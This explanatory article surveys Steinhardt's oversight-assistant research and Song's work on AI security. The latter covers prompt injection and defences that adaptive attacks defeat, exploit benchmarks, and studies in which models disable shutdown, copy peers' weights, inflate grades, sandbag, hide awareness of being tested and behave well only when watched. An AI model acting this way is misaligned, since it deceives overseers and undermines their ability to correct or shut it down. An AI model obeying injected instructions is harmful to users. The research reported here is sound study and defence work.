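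Later methods use a second model to interpret the first. In *LatentQA*, posted in 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations while it processed the user's next message. They then trained a second language model to answer questions from those activations without seeing the instruction, such as how the assistant would speak. After training on many such cases, the second model could recover hidden instructions and facts about the people or things in a text more accurately than earlier methods could. The researchers could also choose an answer and adjust the first model until the second gave that answer, which changed the first model's behaviour accordingly.

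An examiner that answers in fluent English is much easier to use than a list of attention heads. It is also easier to believe when it is wrong, because a language model can guess a plausible answer without reading the activations correctly. One check is to plant a secret in the subject model and see whether the examiner finds it. Researchers did this with Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, examiners of the same general kind, using a subject model that gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The examiner extracted the word and also uncovered misalignment introduced by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Training the examiner on more data of more kinds improved it.

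The models being studied have since grown much larger. Transluce's *Research* page lists *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, from August 2026. A trillion parameters is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small. The kind of hand analysis done in 2022 is infeasible at that scale, because even Llama 3.1 70B, a much smaller model, has 2.3 million neurons.

Examiners can also learn without question-and-answer pairs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated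 but did not say so. A tester who reads only the model's answers would miss this, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### Turning questions into experiments

Steinhardt wants a single assistant that could investigate problems of this kind on request. His plan, Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026), starts from the idea that many questions about a model can be rewritten as experiments on it. An experimenter can change the model's input, alter its activations or retrain it, then measure its answers or activations. A Python program can describe these steps exactly.

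The example program for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, starts from a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems. A language model writes 20 tasks that fit the description. The subject model does each task twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without. Another language model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. The program reports the description and whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points higher without the label.

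Running the program forwards shows whether one type of task produces a gap. An overseer wants to go the other way and learn which types of task produce one. By Bayes' rule,

P(description | gap) ∝ P(gap | description) × P(description).

The program has to choose the description first, but it can print the results in a different order, with the gap first and the description last. The assistant reads these records from start to finish and learns to predict each result from the code and the results before it. An overseer can then write "true" where the gap would appear and let the assistant fill in a description.

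This gives the assistant a practically unlimited supply of exercises with known answers. Transluce aims for about 100,000 programs with about 10,000 inputs each, or a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Steinhardt estimates that at least 10,000 papers on the science of machine learning exist and that each would yield about 10 experiments. An AI model would translate the papers into code. A mistranslation does little harm, since the assistant learns from what the code does and not from what the paper reported. The inputs need more care because they determine P(description) in the formula, so an odd selection would teach the assistant odd expectations. Steinhardt lists the choice of inputs as a part of the plan that still needs testing.

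He writes that the training data "can never be 'wrong'". The data does correctly record what the program printed, but the program may be a poor test of the question. A subject model that detects tests without the label would underperform with and without it, and so show no gap. Another might become more cautious when a prompt contains the word "safety", and the rater might mistake caution for lack of skill. Chance can also produce a gap. If the ratings of individual replies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of 20 replies has a standard error of about 0.63. A model that never sandbags would then still show a gap above 1.5 about 0.9% of the time, which means about 90 false alarms among 10,000 harmless descriptions. An overseer can remove most of them by running the program again with new tasks, which is why the plan has the assistant hand over its code.

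Prediction alone will rarely find behaviour that occurs only under unusual conditions. A second phase of training therefore lets the assistant reason, try something, see the result and try again. When the goal is to find prompts that cause a certain behaviour, the assistant proposes a whole distribution q of prompts x and responses y, and its reward is the average over that distribution of

log P₀(x) + log P(y | x) − log q(x, y) + λ × J.

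The first term favours prompts that look natural, the second favours responses that the subject model would give, and the third favours variety. J is a judge's verdict on whether the behaviour occurred, and λ sets how much that verdict counts. Steinhardt illustrates this with an invented search for prompts that make a model switch languages spontaneously. The judge gives prompts that ask for a switch a score of 0.09, because obeying a request isn't spontaneous. Prompts that happen to contain a foreign phrase score 0.44. A wider family of prompts on topics tied to another language, such as the Portuguese word "saudade", scores 0.66.

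In a last phase, the assistant would learn to take questions in ordinary language and reply with a program, an explanation of why the program captures the question, and inputs that produce the behaviour.

### What exists so far

Steinhardt published the plan with tests that it could fail. In the first stage, assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters learn single tasks from about 10,000 records each. In the second, training on about 100 tasks at once should make an assistant better at each of them. In the third, with 1 to 10 million records and 30 to 100 billion parameters, an assistant should for the first time handle a task well without being trained specifically for it. He took the pattern from the early GPT models, whose average error fell smoothly as they grew, while success on a particular task often stayed at chance level until the model reached a certain size.

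Transluce is still training these models. Its published work since July deals with separate parts of the problem. *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*, from November 2026, addresses one of the harder examples in the plan, predicting what a model will learn from new training data. This can include strange side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on old-fashioned bird names began to respond as if it were the nineteenth century. In the plan, the task is to find training data in which a behaviour appears less than 1% of the time but which causes the model to show that behaviour more than 30% of the time elsewhere.

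A scaling law describes how performance changes with the amount of data or the size of a model. The first stage is supposed to show regular improvement of this kind, but only on one family of tasks. The second and third stages have to test whether skill at predicting the effects of training carries over to finding sandbagging or hidden goals.

### Can the examiner be fooled?

Steinhardt had made the general case for oversight assistants in an essay in January 2026. He argued that a specialised examiner could stay ahead of the models it examines because faults are comparatively easy to check once found, which makes training data plentiful. For instance, it is difficult to find a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware, but simple to confirm one. As evidence, he cited a small model that Transluce had trained to describe what individual neurons respond to, which did better than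 the much larger GPT-4.

A reader on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, doubted that checking is always easy, because some reward hacks could fool expert programmers and nobody might be able to tell if a model quietly did poor work on safety research. Steinhardt replied that complicated properties should break down into simpler ones that people can check, and that an assistant which understood the parts and how they combine could then judge the whole. This is plausible for a program with a hidden flaw, which someone can trace line by line, but less clear for mediocre research, where each step may be defensible and the fault lies in which ideas the model did not pursue.

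Another reader asked whether the neuron-describing model had learned to write descriptions that merely scored well. Steinhardt answered that the researchers scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's actual activations. He conceded that descriptions could still be tailored to the predicting model and that this was "probably happening", but said that the higher-scoring ones also looked better when his team checked some by hand.

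The first reader also worried that a subject model trained to satisfy an examiner may learn to deceive it, even if the examiner is superhuman at grading. Developers could instead use the examiner only for audits, which would give the subject model less opportunity to learn the examiner's weaknesses, but then they could not use it to correct the model directly. Steinhardt hoped that a sufficiently powerful examiner would catch a scheming subject model. He added that examiners can be much smaller than the models they examine, which makes them less likely to develop strange tendencies of their own.

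Steinhardt largely agreed with the concern that training a model against an examiner could teach it to fool the examiner. He also questioned whether developers should keep shaping models by rewarding and penalising their answers, which he compared to electroshock therapy. If researchers understood which training data leads to which behaviour, they might be able to change the data instead, and the model would have no grader to fool.

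## Song: AI as a target, a tool and a source of attacks

Song's early work on AI was about how outsiders can fool models. In 2018 she and her colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. People could still read it, but an image classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in about 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. In 2019 she and Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, led work showing that language models can memorise rare private details in their training text. The team recovered credit card and social security numbers from a model trained on a company's emails. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed either problem.

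### Instructions hidden in data

Attackers can use a simpler method against agents, called prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the material it should work on as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in either part. If an assistant that summarises email opens a message containing the line "forward the last ten invoices to this address", it might send the invoices.

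David Wagner, a Berkeley computer security researcher, developed a defence called SecAlign with his students and outside colleagues. It separates the request from the data with reserved markers, and a filter strips those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The researchers train the model on requests whose data contains a planted instruction. Each request comes with two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the planted instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. In the group's tests after this training, simple injections almost never worked, and attacks that used an algorithm to search for the most effective wording succeeded less than 15% of the time.

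Those results did not hold up in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences, including a version of SecAlign, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Training of this kind makes a model less likely to obey instructions in its data, but an attacker who knows the defence can look for wording that the model will still obey. A developer who gives an agent access to email or money should therefore assume that some injections will work.

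### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Attackers can also use agents as tools. To measure how good agents are at this work, Song's group built *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. The flaws come from a Google service that feeds odd inputs to open-source programs to see what makes them crash. The developers had already fixed each flaw, so the benchmark includes versions of the program from before and after the fix.

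The agent receives the older version and a short description of the flaw, typically 24 words. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can revise the input after seeing what happens. The main score counts inputs that crash the older version but not the newer one, because this shows that the agent triggered the described flaw rather than another one nearby. The median project has 387,491 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven lines.

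In spring 2025 the best combination of model and software scored 11.9%. It probably had not just memorised published reports, since it did about as well on flaws made public after its training data ended. Because the agent learns from the description roughly where to look, the score measures skill at reproducing known flaws, which is easier than finding new ones. But some of the agents' inputs also crashed the latest versions of the programs, which led the group to discover 15 zero-days.

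In *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, a talk on her group's results, Song (2025) reported that the agents had found 35 zero-days by November. They had often spent only a few dollars to find them, in software that automatic tools had tested for years. Claude Sonnet 4 had solved about 18% of the known flaws in one try, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, solved about 28%. When Anthropic allowed 30 tries at each flaw, Sonnet 4.5 solved about 67%.

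If all flaws were equally difficult and the tries were independent, 30 tries would have solved

1 − 0.72³⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

The flaws must therefore differ greatly in difficulty. For example, the results would fit if a third of the flaws were beyond the model's ability and it had a 42% chance per try at each of the others. More tries would then hardly help with that third. But an attacker can usually choose among many flaws, so the result with 30 tries is a better guide to the danger than the result with one.

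The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, considers the newest models' ability to find real flaws "on trend" and cites work by a Berkeley team in spring 2025 as an earlier point on that trend.

To go from crashing a program to taking over a computer, an attacker usually has to use the flaw to run their own code. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues tested AI agents on this step in May 2026, using 898 cases: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to retrieve a secret string that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. Another AI model then checks whether the agent used the intended flaw.

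Given two hours per case, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded in 15. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview reached 204 and was still making progress at the end. Mythos Preview also got the string 69 times, and GPT-5.5 90 times, through flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. The scores exclude these cases, so they understate how often the agents broke in.

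The researchers had switched off standard software defences, such as placing data at unpredictable addresses in memory. When the agents retried their solved cases with these defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120. The companies had also removed their own safeguards for the experiment. With OpenAI's usual filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress. The danger from a model therefore depends a lot on who can use it without filters and how easily others can get around them.

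### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can use the same agents to find flaws first, but Song expects AI to help attackers more in the near term, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw while a defender has to fix them all. If a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its developers have a 99% chance of finding and fixing each, there is still a 63% chance that at least one remains.

A fix also doesn't protect people until they install it, and Song cited an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to do so. In the meantime, the fix can help attackers. In CyberGym, agents reproduced flaws much more often when they could see how the developers had changed the code. Delays in installing fixes are more dangerous if agents can do this quickly and cheaply.

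Some security experts, however, believe that well-established controls can largely contain the threat from AI agents, as Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. The ExploitGym results partly support this view, since standard defences stopped most of the attacks that had worked without them. But these defences help only the organisations that use them. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put that window at months. Some of the signatories sell security products and so benefit from alarm. Still, a hospital that needs 471 days to install a fix will not be ready in a few months.

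Song's preferred remedy is code that comes with a proof of its security, an approach known as secure by construction. The proof also covers flaws that nobody has found, so an attacker can no longer succeed by finding one that the developers missed. Writing such proofs by hand is slow, so Song wants AI to do it. The AI does not have to be trustworthy, because a simple program can check each step of the proof.

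The specification is harder to check. Suppose a hospital asks for software that never shows a patient's record to anyone except the patient's doctors. A program that shows nothing to anybody meets this specification. So does one that reveals a diagnosis through the time it takes to respond, if the specification covers only what appears on the screen. Designers of reward functions have the same difficulty writing down everything they want.

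In Song's Schmidt Sciences project, AI would write the specification as well as the code. A model that misunderstands what the hospital needs could make the same mistake in both, and the proof would still succeed. Someone who knows those needs would have to read the specification.

For many flaws, though, the specification is easy to write. The three most common types of crash in CyberGym, about 60% of all crashes, occur when a program reads memory that it should not read or has not yet filled. The rule against this is the same for every program, so nobody has to work out what a particular customer wants. CyberGym probably exaggerates the share of such flaws, because it includes only flaws that automatic detectors recognise. If a web shop lets one customer see another's invoices, it breaks no rule about memory, and only someone who knows how the shop should work can write the rule against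 that.

Provably secure code will also take time to replace existing software. Most of that software has no formal specification, and a project with hundreds of thousands of lines would need extensive rewriting before anyone could prove much about it. This approach is therefore most useful for new code and small, critical components, while the near-term danger Song describes is mainly in old code.

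Even an agent built from flawless code can take harmful actions. After several organisations disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They asked developers to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default. They also called for an international body to set standards for less strict arrangements and to record failures, which organisations would have to report. Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the *Science* warning with Song and Dragan, signed the letter, but Dragan's name is not on it.

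The signatories argued that one could blame the escapes on misaligned models or on careless security, and that both need work. Disconnecting a model from the internet makes its intentions matter less but also limits its usefulness. Once a model has internet access, safety depends partly on how well people can predict what it will do.

### Models that protect other models

Song's group has studied a behaviour that developers might not have predicted, in which AI models protect other models from being shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, Yujin Potter, Song and colleagues gave eight leading models tasks at a fictional company. If a model did its task properly, the company would shut down another AI model, its peer. The researchers never asked the model to protect the peer and only let it learn how the two had worked together.

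*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an outside replication, describes the six scenarios in detail. In one, the model grades a financial report. The figures show steady losses, so the company's rules require a C, which leads to the peer's shutdown. In another, the model marks 20 of the peer's answers, most of which are bad enough that an honest score falls below the pass mark. A third adds a settings file that the model could use to turn off the shutdown. A fourth compares how the model behaves when it believes people are watching and when it believes they are not.

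The last two take place on a server that the company is about to shut down, which holds the peer model's weights (the numbers that make it up). The model being tested is told either to move only recent files or to delete files to free up space. The researchers watched for models that copied the weights to safety instead.

They varied the history between the two models, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good relationship, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. They counted tampering and copying directly from the model's actions. To detect inflated grades, they had a language model extract the scores, then compared them with a baseline.

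All eight models protected their peers in some way, even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gave figures from an earlier version of the study with seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with a good history in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro changed the file's date so that it would qualify for the transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

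A peer's presence also made most of the models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. In one trial, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner".

The replication retested five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, with more protection for better peers. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original results, but the rate for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure therefore describes one model at one time and is not a good estimate of how often a company would see this behaviour.

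### Why they do it

Song told Kahn that her team did not know the cause. The paper's possible explanations include playing a role, repeating patterns from training data, overgeneralizing a lesson about avoiding harm, and having a real motive to preserve other models.

When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against a special loyalty among AI systems and fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, which the models may have learned from safety training or from stories about offices. But an evaluator that falsifies results to protect a colleague is still unreliable, and Steinhardt's plan for oversight assistants depends on AI models that report honestly on other models.

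Safety training may also change the form the behaviour takes without reducing it much. The replication compared three successive training stages of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. Copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have seen a large improvement. This was one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

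Researchers also dispute how much the prompts cause such behaviour. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve a goal. The scheming nearly disappeared without this language, which businesses almost never use. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

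The reply answers that particular objection. In the earlier experiments, a model that avoided shutdown could still finish its task, so too much emphasis on the task could explain the resistance. In Song's experiments, the model has to do its task badly to save the peer. But a prompt can suggest an action in other ways. The files in her scenarios describe a trusted partner and a threat to it, which is enough to suggest a story in which a good colleague steps in.

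Other experiments show that the prompt's wording matters a lot but does not fully explain the behavior. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown in one task once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Resistance again depended on the wording, but some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of five agents, adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming, although agents sometimes schemed without one.

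A useful test of peer-preservation would be to tell the models plainly that the company is entitled to shut the peer down and that an accurate evaluation takes priority. If the behaviour stopped, the models had probably misjudged what the company wanted. If it continued, a motive that overrides instructions would be more plausible.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that, outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents built a message board and took unauthorised actions on behalf of other agents during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But the agents were working on similar tasks, so this is evidence that they cooperated in unwanted ways, not that they were trying to save each other from shutdown.

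Song advises monitoring both models' written reasoning and their actions. The reasoning would often reveal peer-preservation. In the replication, 99% of the misbehaving runs by the model Kimi K2.5 included reasoning that acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead. However, *SchemeArena* found agents that schemed with no sign of it in their reasoning, and monitoring actions alone sometimes increased scheming in closed models.

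A company that uses one model to evaluate another can also take the easier precaution of not telling the evaluator what happens to a model that fails. It would have to keep that information out of the evaluator's files too, because the models in Song's experiments found it there.
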